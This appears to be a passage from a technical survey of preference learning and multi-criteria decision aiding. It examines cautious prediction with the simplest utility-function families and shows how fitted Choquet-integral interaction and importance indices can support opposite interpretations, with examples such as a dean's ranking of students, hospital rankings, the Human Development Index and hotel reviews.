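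To combine the simplest families, Gilbert and colleagues take their union, a single family that contains all their terms. Anything settled under the union is settled under each simplest family, but the union can lose conclusions that they all share. Their example is a person with the ranking

$$\{a_1, a_2, a_3\} \succ \{a_4\} \succ \varnothing \succ \{a_2, a_3\}$$

where ∅ is the alternative with no attributes. One simplest family has terms for $a_1$, $a_3$ and $a_4$, and the other has terms for $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_4$. Both put $\{a_1\}$ above $\{a_2\}$. The union has a term for each of the four attributes, and the values 3, 5, −6 and 1 fit the ranking while putting $\{a_2\}$ above $\{a_1\}$. Gilbert and colleagues accept this loss because predictions from one family are easier to explain.

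Their follow-up drops the union and predicts A over B only if every compatible function in every simplest family ranks A above B. Listing those families could take too long, so the method uses an integer program to search for a counterexample: a simplest family with values that fit the answers but rank B at least as high as A. If none exists, the method predicts A over B. Gilbert and colleagues prove that the lowest possible degree can be found efficiently, but that finding the smallest number of terms is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

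The two versions give different results for the phone buyer's original three answers. Four families tie as the simplest that fit. Each omits the term for one of the four features and so treats that feature as worthless. Their union is the additive model, which settles 26 pairs, but the four families agree on 38. One of the twelve additional pairs is $\{a_4\}$ over $\{a_1, a_3\}$. The values 3, 4, 5 and 6 fit everything she said and give the opposite preference, so this prediction depends on assuming that some feature is worth exactly nothing to her.

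### Fewer predictions, more of them correct

In the five-attribute simulations described earlier, Gilbert and colleagues gave each simulated decision maker a randomly drawn family of terms and random values. Each decision maker sorted up to 25 alternatives, and the researchers tested predictions on pairs drawn from ten random alternatives. The cautious method made fewer predictions than either a linear program that picks one function or a support vector machine, but its predictions were more often right.

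The cautious method made so few predictions at first that its measured accuracy was very uncertain, but its lead in accuracy was clear after about 15 sorted alternatives. When the simulated people had more interactions between attributes, the method needed more data to make many predictions, but its lead was larger after 25 alternatives. Learning the family from the answers worked about as well as knowing it in advance. The number of predictions sometimes fell when a new answer forced the method to widen the family.

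The follow-up used eight attributes and 12 rating levels. When the cautious method made predictions about alternatives with different ratings, its accuracy was almost always above 85%. The support vector machine and a linear regression were less accurate but made a prediction for every pair. Gilbert and colleagues also tested the methods on the film ratings of 50 users of IMDb, an online film database, describing each film by eight genres.

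| Method | Pairs predicted | Share of predictions correct | Share of pairs with different ratings predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious method | 60% | 76% | 83% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 55% | 92% |
| Linear regression | 100% | 55% | 90% |
| Nearest neighbours | 82% | 48% | 65% |

The measure on which the cautious method leads by 76% to 55% counts every prediction about two equally rated films as an error. The support vector machine predicted every pair, so the last column gives its accuracy on pairs where the user rated one film higher, which was 92%. Together, its scores of 55% and 92% imply that about 40% of the pairs had equal ratings, which accounts for most of its errors.

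At least part of the cautious method's advantage therefore comes from making no prediction about films the user rated equally. That is useful if equal ratings mean the user has no preference, but the advantage doesn't show that the method is better at telling which of two films someone prefers. The paper also describes the training set inconsistently, both as 90% of between 45 and 100 films and as 5 to 10 films.

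A separate experiment in *A Hybrid Approach to Preference Learning with Interaction Terms*, by Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, shows the effect of the family itself more clearly. They generated preferences over eight attributes and compared what three families predicted from the same answers. The first was the true family that had generated the preferences. The second contained all combinations of attributes up to the smallest size that could fit the answers. The third was the most probable family according to a Bayesian method whose prior favours small combinations. Each cell gives the share of pairs predicted, followed by the share of those predictions that were correct, leaving out pairs in the same category.

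| Stated comparisons | True family | All combinations up to the smallest size that fits | Most probable family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–200 | 6%, 100% | 21%, 97% | 22%, 96% |
| 200–400 | 34%, 100% | 69%, 99% | 70%, 98% |
| 400–600 | 41%, 100% | 70%, 99% | 75%, 99% |

The true family made no wrong predictions, which is guaranteed whenever the class contains the right function. But with little data it predicted only 6% of the pairs. The other two families predicted more than three times as many, and only 3% or 4% of their predictions were wrong. Even an analyst who knew the true family might prefer a simpler one if a few errors are acceptable.

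The same paper illustrates how much the scoring matters. With at least 250 comparisons, a support vector machine made a prediction for every pair, and only 68% of its predictions counted as correct. However, it was right about 98% of the time on pairs in different categories.

### Reasons to prefer simple models

The best argument for restricting the model is that a model able to fit any set of preferences predicts very little. If the phone buyer had ranked 15 of the 16 phones, a model with every possible term could still place the sixteenth anywhere in the ranking, because that phone's utility could take any value.

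Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, make a similar point about consumers whose purchases a researcher observes at different prices. Finding a utility function that explains past purchases is easier than finding one that predicts future ones. They cite a proof by Beigman and Vohra that no method can guarantee useful predictions in every situation from a finite number of purchases if the researcher assumes only that utility rises with the amount of each good. Prediction becomes possible when the researcher assumes a narrower class of utility functions. For linear utility functions, Zadimoghaddam and Roth's method needs a number of observations roughly proportional to the square of the number of goods.

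This shows that an analyst needs some restriction, but not which one. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) gives a more specific reason to prefer models with few terms. Suppose a model has d possible terms and the analyst has n comparisons. Without further assumptions, the error in estimating the terms can't in general fall below the order of d/n. If only k terms differ from zero, the corresponding limit is

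$$\frac{k}{n} \log \frac{d}{k}$$

With eight attributes, there are 255 possible terms. If 12 of them matter, the second limit is about a seventh of the first, ignoring constants. This reduction holds only if the person's preferences depend on few terms, as the formula assumes.

Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024) write in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* that the right complexity depends on the amount of data as well as on the relationship being learned. They warn that a very flexible class tends to overfit, fitting the known cases, including their errors, more closely than the evidence warrants. This leads to bad predictions for an analyst who picks one function. For an analyst who reports only conclusions that hold under all the functions considered, the main effect of flexibility is fewer predictions.

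### Simple by what measure?

A critic can reply that the definition of "simple" is itself arbitrary. The follow-up by Gilbert and colleagues considers four definitions: the lowest degree, the fewest terms, the smallest total size of the attribute sets, and these three criteria applied in that order. The choice matters for the woman with the penalty of 10, whose true family is among the simplest if we count only terms but not if we minimise the degree first.

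The measure also depends on how the analyst describes the alternatives. Her utility function has five terms when each attribute records that a feature is present. If each attribute instead records that the feature is absent, her preferences are unchanged but the function has eight terms, because the single penalty for three features becomes several smaller corrections.

The Choquet integral has the same problem. Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2023), in *Learning Preference Models with Sparse Interactions of Criteria*, give a capacity on three criteria that needs four terms if the analyst combines scores by their minimum and seven if the analyst uses their maximum. Each alternative gets the same utility from both formulas. They also object to limiting the size of interactions in advance. A preference for alternatives that do well on all of ten criteria is easy to state, but representing it can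 require a term for all ten together, which a limit to pairs rules out. They propose using as few interactions as the data allow, whatever their size.

Simplicity can also lead to bold predictions from very little evidence. Suppose another buyer has said only that she prefers $\{a_1, a_2\}$ to $\{a_3, a_4\}$ and to $\{a_1, a_3\}$. A utility function with one term can fit both answers, by giving either $a_2$ a positive value or $a_3$ a negative value. Both families put $\{a_2\}$ above $\{a_1, a_3, a_4\}$, so both versions of the cautious method predict that she will prefer $\{a_2\}$. But an additive function with the values 3, 3, 1 and 1 also fits her answers, and it gives $\{a_1, a_3, a_4\}$ a utility of 5 against 3 for $\{a_2\}$. The method's prediction depends on treating features she has barely discussed as worthless to her.

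A prediction from the simplest families is unsupported if we allow the wider class. The simulations suggest that such a prediction is often still a good bet. But the simulated people had preferences that fit the model exactly, with a limited number of terms, so the results provide little evidence about how often real people's preferences are simple in the method's sense.

The case for assuming a particular model is stronger when the analyst has evidence about the kind of preference. If earlier phone buyers rarely showed interactions between features, an additive model is a reasonable starting point for the next buyer. The hybrid method makes its assumption explicit as a prior over families, so an analyst could change the prior and see which predictions change. But the method then keeps only the most probable family, so the analyst has again picked one candidate among many.

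### Letting the decision maker choose the detail

Arcidiacono and colleagues defend richer models on different grounds. They see a model as a language in which the decision maker can express her preferences in as much detail as she wants. In this view, an analyst should judge a model by how well it supports the conversation and whether its arguments convince the decision maker, not only by how few assumptions it needs to predict well.

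Arcidiacono and colleagues give the example of a dean who cares more about physics than mathematics among students with high marks, and the reverse among students with low marks. Among strong students, she also prefers balanced marks, but among weak students she prefers those who do relatively well in at least one subject. The paper shows that no weighted sum reproduces her ranking of six students, even with separate weights for high and low marks, and uses a Choquet integral whose capacity changes with the level of the marks.

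An additive function with a suitable curve for each subject also fits the dean's ranking. It could give a mark of 25 much more value than slightly lower marks, and add less and less value for each mark above 26. So the ranking alone doesn't require any interaction between the subjects. The case for the richer model depends on the dean's reasons, which she can discuss with the analyst.

Even a model that fits every ranking requires transitive preferences, so it excludes people whose preferences run in a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. No utility function can represent such a cycle. According to LIP6, a computer science laboratory in Paris, a 2025 thesis by Mohamed Ouaguenouni adds terms for cyclic preferences.

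Every class of utility functions involves some assumptions, so the analyst can state which ones each prediction depends on. For example, the prediction that the phone buyer prefers $\{a_3, a_4\}$ to $\{a_1, a_4\}$ depends on the assumption that $a_1$ and $a_4$ are not worth much more together than apart. The buyer can say whether that is true for her.

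## Whether fitted importance and interaction can be interpreted

Many analysts who fit a Choquet integral want to explain a decision maker's preferences as well as predict them. They compute summary numbers from the fitted capacity and use them to tell her that one criterion matters most to her, or that two criteria reinforce each other. But many capacities usually fit her answers, and different ones can lead to opposite explanations.

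### Importance and interaction

The Shapley importance of a criterion is the average weight it adds when it joins a group of other criteria. With N as the set of all n criteria, the importance of criterion i is

$$V_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[ \mu(S \cup \{i\}) - \mu(S) \right]$$

The interaction index compares what two criteria add to a group together with what they add separately:

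$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!} \left[ \mu(S \cup \{i,j\}) - \mu(S \cup \{i\}) - \mu(S \cup \{j\}) + \mu(S) \right]$$

For a 2-additive capacity, every bracket in this sum has the same value, so the index equals the pair term, $\mu(\{i,j\}) - \mu(\{i\}) - \mu(\{j\})$.

The importances add up to 1, and the index for a pair lies between −1 and 1. Analysts usually read a positive index as complementarity, a negative one as redundancy and zero as independence. Another way of writing the 2-additive Choquet integral shows why:

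$$C_\mu(x) = \sum_i V_i x_i - \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i<j} I_{ij}\, |x_i - x_j|$$

An alternative's utility starts as a weighted average of its scores. It falls when the scores differ on two criteria with a positive interaction index, and rises when they differ on two with a negative index. The usual reading therefore correctly describes how one particular capacity treats scores, but it describes the decision maker only if her answers support that capacity over the others that fit them.

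### Opposite readings of the same dean

The dean prefers marks of 11 in statistics and 9 in language to 13 and 7 for students strong in mathematics (16 out of 20), and the reverse for weak ones (6 out of 20). Mayag and Bouyssou list nine 2-additive capacities that reproduce both preferences when the marks are used directly as scores. The interaction between mathematics and statistics is 0 in one of them, 0.1 in another and −0.63 in a third. The table compares the two capacities whose interactions have opposite signs, with marks in the order mathematics, statistics, language.

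| | Capacity A | Capacity B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of mathematics alone | 0 | 0.685 |
| Weight of statistics alone | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Weight of language alone | 0 | 0.315 |
| Interaction of mathematics and statistics | 0.1 | −0.63 |
| Interaction of mathematics and language | 0.65 | 0 |
| Interaction of statistics and language | 0 | −0.1 |
| (16, 11, 9) against (16, 13, 7) | 9.7 to 9.1 | 13.995 to 13.765 |
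| (6, 13, 7) against (6, 11, 9) | 7.75 to 7.25 | 11.325 to 10.295 |
| (16, 6, 6) against (10, 10, 10) | 6 to 10 | 12.85 to 10 |

Under capacity A, for example, the student with marks of 16, 11 and 9 gets 0.25 × 11 for statistics, 0.1 × 11 for mathematics with statistics, and 0.65 × 9 for mathematics with language, for a total of 9.7. An analyst who happened to use A would tell the dean that she treats mathematics and statistics as complementary, while one who used B would tell her that she treats them as redundant.

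The last row shows that the two capacities also disagree about students she has not compared. A student with marks of 16, 6 and 6 has at least 6 in every subject and 10 more than that in mathematics, so the utility is 6 plus 10 times the weight of mathematics alone. This gives 6 under A and 12.85 under B. A student with 10 in every subject gets 10 under both, so A ranks this student above the first and B ranks them below.

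Her two preferences leave this open because they only require that

$$2\mu(\{M,S\}) < 1 + \mu(\{M\}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2\mu(\{S\}) > \mu(\{S,L\})$$

where M, S and L are the three subjects. The weight of mathematics alone can be anything from 0 to just under 1. The interaction between mathematics and statistics can take any value strictly between −1 and 0.5.

Shapley importance can't be safely interpreted either. Mathematics has nearly the same importance under A (0.375) and B (0.37), but its contributions differ. Under A it adds nothing on its own and 0.75 when it joins the other two subjects, while under B it adds 0.685 on its own and only 0.055 when it joins them. Other compatible capacities give it an importance close to 0 or close to 1. For instance, terms of 0.495 for statistics, 0.49 for language and 0.015 for mathematics with language reproduce both of her preferences and give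 mathematics an importance below 0.01.

Her answers do support some conclusions. The three interactions can't all be zero, because no weighted sum fits her answers. Adding her two preferences also shows that mathematics must have a larger interaction with language than with statistics, as it does in both columns of the table. An analyst can therefore tell her that, in this model, mathematics combines better with language than with statistics.

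That conclusion depends on the capacity being 2-additive, because the order of the two interactions reverses under some compatible general capacities. The *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* defends 2-additive capacities as a compromise between a weighted sum, which is too simple, and a general capacity, which is too hard to elicit. This is a reasonable argument for using them, but not evidence of how the dean combines subjects.

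### Necessary and possible interaction

Mayag and Bouyssou apply the distinction between necessary and possible preferences to the sign of the interaction index. An interaction is necessarily positive if the index is above zero under every compatible capacity, and possibly positive if it is above zero under at least one. They define necessary and possible negative and zero interactions in the same way, and argue that analysts should interpret only necessary interactions.

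A zero interaction between two criteria is provably never necessary if the decision maker has stated only strict preferences. Strict preferences leave gaps between the utilities of the alternatives she compared, so the analyst can increase a pair term by a tiny amount and rescale the capacity without changing any of her stated preferences. The analyst therefore cannot prove exact independence from strict preferences alone, but may not need to. If every compatible capacity put the interaction index between −0.01 and 0.01, the analyst could safely say that the two criteria hardly interact.

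Mayag and Bouyssou prove a more troubling result about yes-or-no alternatives, which are either satisfactory or neutral on each criterion. The utility of such an alternative is the weight of the group of criteria on which it is satisfactory, so comparing these alternatives looks like a direct way to learn a capacity. If a decision maker states only strict preferences among alternatives that are satisfactory on at most two criteria, and some 2-additive capacity fits those preferences, then some compatible capacity makes every interaction positive.

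The proof sorts the alternatives into layers, placing each alternative above all those it must beat. The bottom layer gets the value 0, and layer k gets $(2n)^k$. With three criteria, the layers above the bottom get 6, 36, 216 and so on. An alternative that is satisfactory on two criteria lies above the alternatives that are satisfactory on just one of them, so it is worth at least six times as much as either, and more than both together. Dividing all the values by a constant turns them into a capacity. Her answers give only an order, and the construction widens the gaps between the values, much as the values 1, 2, 4 and 8 do for the phone features.

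Strict preferences among these alternatives therefore can't establish that two criteria are redundant without a statement of indifference. Suppose she is indifferent between an alternative that is satisfactory on i alone and one that is satisfactory on both i and j, but prefers one that is satisfactory on j alone to one that is neutral on everything. Then j has value by itself but adds nothing when i is already satisfactory, so the interaction must be negative. Mayag and Bouyssou prove that, for yes-or-no alternatives, a negative interaction is necessary only when her answers imply this pattern or the same pattern with i and j swapped.

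They had no matching result for positive interactions. Kaldjob Kaldjob, Mayag and Bouyssou (2022), in *On the robustness of the sign of nonadditivity index*, obtained one for a related index, which compares the weight of a group with the weights of its parts. If the decision maker states no indifference, they can give every non-empty group a weight of at least 2/3 without changing the order of her preferences. Any two of these weights add up to more than 1, so the index is negative for every group. With general capacities, which this construction uses, the same strict ranking of yes-or-no alternatives can be represented with all criteria complementary or with all of them redundant.

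Preferences involving intermediate scores can determine the sign of the interaction. In an example that Mayag and Bouyssou credit to Patrice Perny, a decision maker prefers both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5). Each criterion alone must then have a weight above 0.5, so the two weights add up to more than 1 and the interaction must be negative.

In the opposite case, the decision maker preferred (0.4, 0.4) to both (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each of her single weights is therefore below 0.4, so her interaction index must exceed 0.2. The minimum-variance rule sets the index just above 0.2, and the largest-gap rule sets it at 1. With either rule, analysts can tell her that the criteria are complementary on these scales, but her answers don't support either figure.

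### Testing the sign by linear programming

For other kinds of alternatives, Mayag and Bouyssou use linear programming, which works because the interaction index is linear in the weights. If some capacity fits the stated preferences, the analyst can test whether the interaction between i and j is necessarily negative, much as in the test for possible preferences. The analyst adds the constraint $I_{ij} \ge 0$ and maximises the margin for strict preferences. The interaction is necessarily negative if no capacity satisfies the constraints or if the best margin is zero. To test whether it is necessarily positive, the analyst reverses the added constraint.

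For the dean's mathematics and statistics, the best margin is 0.667 marks when the index must be at least zero and 1 mark when it must be at most zero. Both margins are positive, so her answers are compatible with either sign. Minimising and maximising the index itself is more informative. It gives a range from −1 to 0.5, so her two answers constrain this interaction very little.

In *On the interpretation of the interaction index between criteria*, Kaldjob Kaldjob, Mayag and Bouyssou (2022) extend this work to general capacities and to groups of more than two criteria. Zero interaction is still never necessary when the decision maker has stated no indifference. They prove this by mixing a compatible capacity with a small share of one that gives weight only to the full set of criteria. If the share is small enough, the mixture still represents her strict preferences, but any interaction index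 that was zero becomes positive.

Kaldjob Kaldjob, Mayag and Bouyssou had shown in *Necessary and Possible Interaction Between Criteria in a General Choquet Integral Model* (2020) that if some capacity fits a set of strict preferences among yes-or-no alternatives, a general capacity with only positive interactions fits them too. The 2022 extension also allows indifference. All the interactions can still be positive unless the decision maker's answers imply that the best alternative, which is satisfactory on every criterion, would be just as good if it were unsatisfactory on one of them. The researchers prove that such answers always rule out an all-positive capacity when there are up to five criteria, and they conjecture that the same is true for more.

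Their hiring example concerns the interaction among education, experience and age. A manager prefers Charles to Bernard and Germaine to Arthur, and is indifferent between Charles and Irene. The researchers conclude that the interaction is not necessarily negative. The capacity they give as evidence assigns Charles and Bernard the same utility, which contradicts the manager's preference. Multiplying every weight except that of the full set by five removes the tie and keeps the interaction index positive, so their conclusion still holds.

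The test is practical for problems of ordinary size. With 12 criteria, a standard solver can handle a general capacity's 4,094 unknown weights and the 24,564 constraints that keep a group's weight from falling when it gains criteria.

### A hospital ranking and the Human Development Index

Mayag had earlier fitted a 2-additive capacity to rank French hospitals for weight-loss surgery. The criteria were activity (operations per year), notoriety (the share of patients from other parts of France), average length of stay, and technicality (the use of modern techniques). The decision maker compared imaginary hospitals that were satisfactory on some criteria and neutral on the rest:

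- activity and length of stay over notoriety and technicality
- activity over notoriety and length of stay
- activity equal to activity and length of stay
- technicality over notoriety
- activity and technicality over length of stay and technicality

The fitted capacity had an interaction of 0.7 between activity and notoriety and −0.1 between activity and length of stay. The original analysis called the first pair complementary and the second redundant. Mayag and Bouyssou show that neither interaction is necessary.

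A weighted sum with no interactions also reproduces all five statements, with weights of 4/7 for activity, 1/7 for notoriety, 0 for length of stay and 2/7 for technicality. The published capacity gives 0.9 to a hospital that is satisfactory on activity and notoriety, and 0.3 to one that is satisfactory on activity and technicality. The weighted sum reverses their order, with scores of 5/7 and 6/7. None of the five statements involves a hospital that is satisfactory on both activity and notoriety, so the decision maker had said nothing that could support an interaction of 0.7.

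The analyst could more easily have established that activity and length of stay were redundant. The decision maker said that a good length of stay adds nothing to good activity, which could have meant either that length of stay was worthless or that it was redundant with activity. The analyst could have asked whether a hospital satisfactory only on length of stay is better than one that is neutral on everything. If the answer had been yes, the negative interaction would have been necessary.

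The United Nations compares countries using the Human Development Index, which since 2010 has been the cube root of the product of three indices, for health, education and income. For example, Switzerland's 2021 indices of 0.9844, 0.9203 and 0.9828 give 0.962. In *A robust interpretation of criteria interactions*, Mayag points out that taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the ranking, so an additive model reproduces the ranking exactly. He then takes the ten highest and ten lowest countries and adds a pair term of 0.000015 for health and education to the equal weights, which leaves their ranking the same. Mayag concludes that analysts can say only that interactions fitted to this ranking are possible.

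An interaction of 0.000015 is too small to matter in practice, and the example doesn't show that a large one would fit. The bigger problem, as the use of logarithms shows, is that even a necessary interaction depends on the scale of the scores.

The geometric mean of two indices ranks (0.4, 0.4) above both (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), by 0.4 to 0.3. If an analyst uses the indices themselves as scores, reproducing this ranking requires the weight on each single index to be below 0.375, so the interaction must be positive. If the analyst uses their logarithms instead, a plain average reproduces the same ranking and the interaction can be zero.

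The same is true of Perny's example, since an additive function fits it if a score of 0.5 is worth less than half as much as a score of 1. But no additive model fits the dean's preferences, whatever the scales.

### What unlimited data could reveal

Suppose an analyst doesn't know the scales but could observe the decision maker's preferences over every possible alternative. *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets* (Timonin, 2015) examines what the analyst could learn from these preferences when there are two criteria. Its theorem assumes that levels vary finely enough for the analyst to find exact matches, and that preferences satisfy conditions that a Choquet integral requires.

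The data can reveal a common scale because the exchange rate between two interacting criteria changes where their scores are equal. Take the earlier capacity in which each criterion alone has weight 0.3 and the two together have weight 1. The utility is

$$0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2 \ \text{ if } x_1 \le x_2, \qquad 0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2 \ \text{ if } x_1 \ge x_2$$

Suppose the criteria are commuting time and floor area. If the exchange rate between minutes and square metres jumps at a commute of 20 minutes and an area of 300 square metres, those two levels have the same score. Jumps at other pairs of levels show which of the remaining commuting times and floor areas have equal scores.

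Timonin proves that the preferences determine the capacity uniquely when both single weights lie strictly between 0 and 1 and don't add up to 1. They also determine the curves that turn levels into scores, apart from a choice of unit and zero that must be the same for both criteria. The analyst can therefore say whether a given commute scores higher than a given floor area. If the Choquet integral is the lower or the higher of the two scores, the analyst can change the curves in any way that keeps scores in order and keeps equal scores equal.

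If the two single weights add up to 1, the model is additive and the exchange rate never jumps, so nothing shows which levels match. The theorem also describes the capacity as unique in this case, but Timonin shows in the 2018 paper that the weights can be almost anything. Suppose an analyst gives light and location a weight of 1/2 each. Doubling every location score and changing the weights to 2/3 for light and 1/3 for location multiplies every utility by 4/3. The rankings stay the same, but light now appears twice as important as location.

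*Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets* (Timonin, 2016) extends the theory to any number of criteria. In this paper, two criteria interact if the exchange rate between them changes somewhere, and criteria belong to the same group if a chain of interacting pairs connects them. The capacity is unique only if all the criteria belong to one group and their scales overlap. Overlap is needed because if the worst level of one criterion scores higher than the best level of another, their scores are never equal and no jump appears.

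When criteria fall into two or more groups that don't interact with each other, an analyst can compare importance only within a group. Suppose light interacts with the view from an office, and rent interacts with commuting time, but neither pair interacts with the other. The analyst can then compare the importance of light and the view, but not that of light and rent. Doubling the scores for rent and commuting time, and adjusting the weights to match, would change the importance of light relative to rent without changing any preference. The interaction index between light and rent is zero whatever scales the analyst uses.

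More questions of the same kind can't solve this problem, because the two sets of weights for light and location imply the same choice between any two offices. In the dean's case, by contrast, asking her about a student with marks of 16, 6 and 6 would eliminate either capacity A or capacity B, because they evaluate that student differently. The difference between the two sets of weights doesn't affect predictions, but it matters to an analyst who wants to say which criterion is more important.

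### Stars as a common scale

Timonin uses a 2012 study of hotel reviews to show how this affects applied work. Li and colleagues analysed TripAdvisor reviews, in which travellers give hotels one to five stars overall and on criteria such as price and location. They fitted a 2-additive Choquet integral for each type of traveller, such as American businessmen or European families, and used Shapley importance and interaction indices to report what each type cared about.

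Timonin objects that the study treats stars as a common scale with equal steps. Four stars for location may not mean the same satisfaction as four stars for price, and going from one star to two may not be worth as much as going from four to five. The stars might only rank hotels on each criterion separately.

This could produce a false interaction. Suppose a reviewer adds up her values for location and cleanliness, and on each criterion one star is worth 0 to her, three stars 0.75 and five stars 1. She prefers a hotel with three stars on both criteria to a hotel with five stars on either one and one star on the other, by 1.5 to 1. An analyst who assumes equal steps gives three stars a score of 0.5. The fitted model can then reproduce her preferences only if each criterion alone has a weight below 0.5, so the interaction must be positive. The analyst would report that she finds location and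 cleanliness complementary, but her preference comes only from valuing three stars nearly as much as five.

This is a reason to distrust the study's interpretations, but it doesn't prove them wrong. Timonin grants that reviewers might use stars to express a general level of satisfaction, and cites psychological research in which people match sensations of different kinds, such as brightness and loudness. Those experiments make a common scale plausible, but they don't show that the steps between stars are equal. Fitting the curves along with the capacity would avoid the assumption, though the computation is much harder and the importances would still be comparable only among criteria that interact enough.

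### Better grounds for an interpretation

One reply to these problems is that Mayag and Bouyssou use too little information. They consider only statements of preference and indifference, and they report a suggestion from Christophe Labreuche that many decision makers are also comfortable saying how strongly they prefer something. GRIP accepts such statements for additive functions, and they are especially useful for interactions. Suppose the dean says that being good at mathematics improves a student who is already good at statistics less than it improves a student who is good at neither. This means that

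$$\mu(\{M,S\}) - \mu(\{S\}) < \mu(\{M\})$$

and for a 2-additive capacity, this makes the interaction negative. One statement about strength of preference thus settles a sign that no number of strict preferences among yes-or-no alternatives could.

Mayag and Bouyssou agree that such statements would make necessary interactions more common, but doubt that analysts can obtain them clearly and reliably. The dean may find it easy to say which student is better but hard to say which improvement is larger. An analyst could check her statement against choices involving intermediate marks, such as a student who is average in both subjects. This would be a good check only if the average mark is halfway between the other two on her scale.

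The decision maker can also state interactions directly, as the hypothetical policy maker did for the Sicilian municipalities. If the dean says that mathematics and statistics are redundant because students good at one tend to be good at the other, the analyst could require a negative index for that pair. Mayag and Bouyssou warn that this constraint may not capture what she means. Redundancy is the usual explanation for her two preferences, yet capacity A reproduces them with a positive index. She may instead be comparing pairs of subjects, and the 2-additive model already reflects that comparison by making mathematics interact more with language than with statistics.

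Even when the interaction index is required to be negative, compatible capacities can give the same student very different utilities. Capacity B meets this requirement and gives the student with marks of 16, 6 and 6 a utility of 12.85. Another compatible capacity has an interaction of −0.05 between mathematics and statistics and gives mathematics alone a weight of 0.05, so the same student gets 6.5. The analyst should therefore show her what a stated interaction implies for particular students and ask whether she agrees.

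An agreed common scale answers Timonin's objection more directly. If the decision maker accepts the scores as comparable across criteria, enough data can determine the capacity even when no criteria interact. The importances are then meaningful relative to those scores. Timonin gives the example of a project manager who judges different workers' achievements against shared milestones. The manager can sensibly say that one worker is further ahead than another, although they do different jobs.

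Agreement means little if the levels that define the scale are unrealistic. In the hospital study, the satisfactory levels were 500 operations a year, an average stay of 0 days, and 100% for both notoriety and technicality. A decision maker can hardly picture a hospital where every patient comes from elsewhere and stays 0 days. If the satisfactory level of activity were 250 operations instead, the weight of activity would measure something different, and its value would probably change. An analyst who reports that activity has an importance of 0.5 should therefore state the levels and ask the decision maker whether she considers them equally satisfactory.
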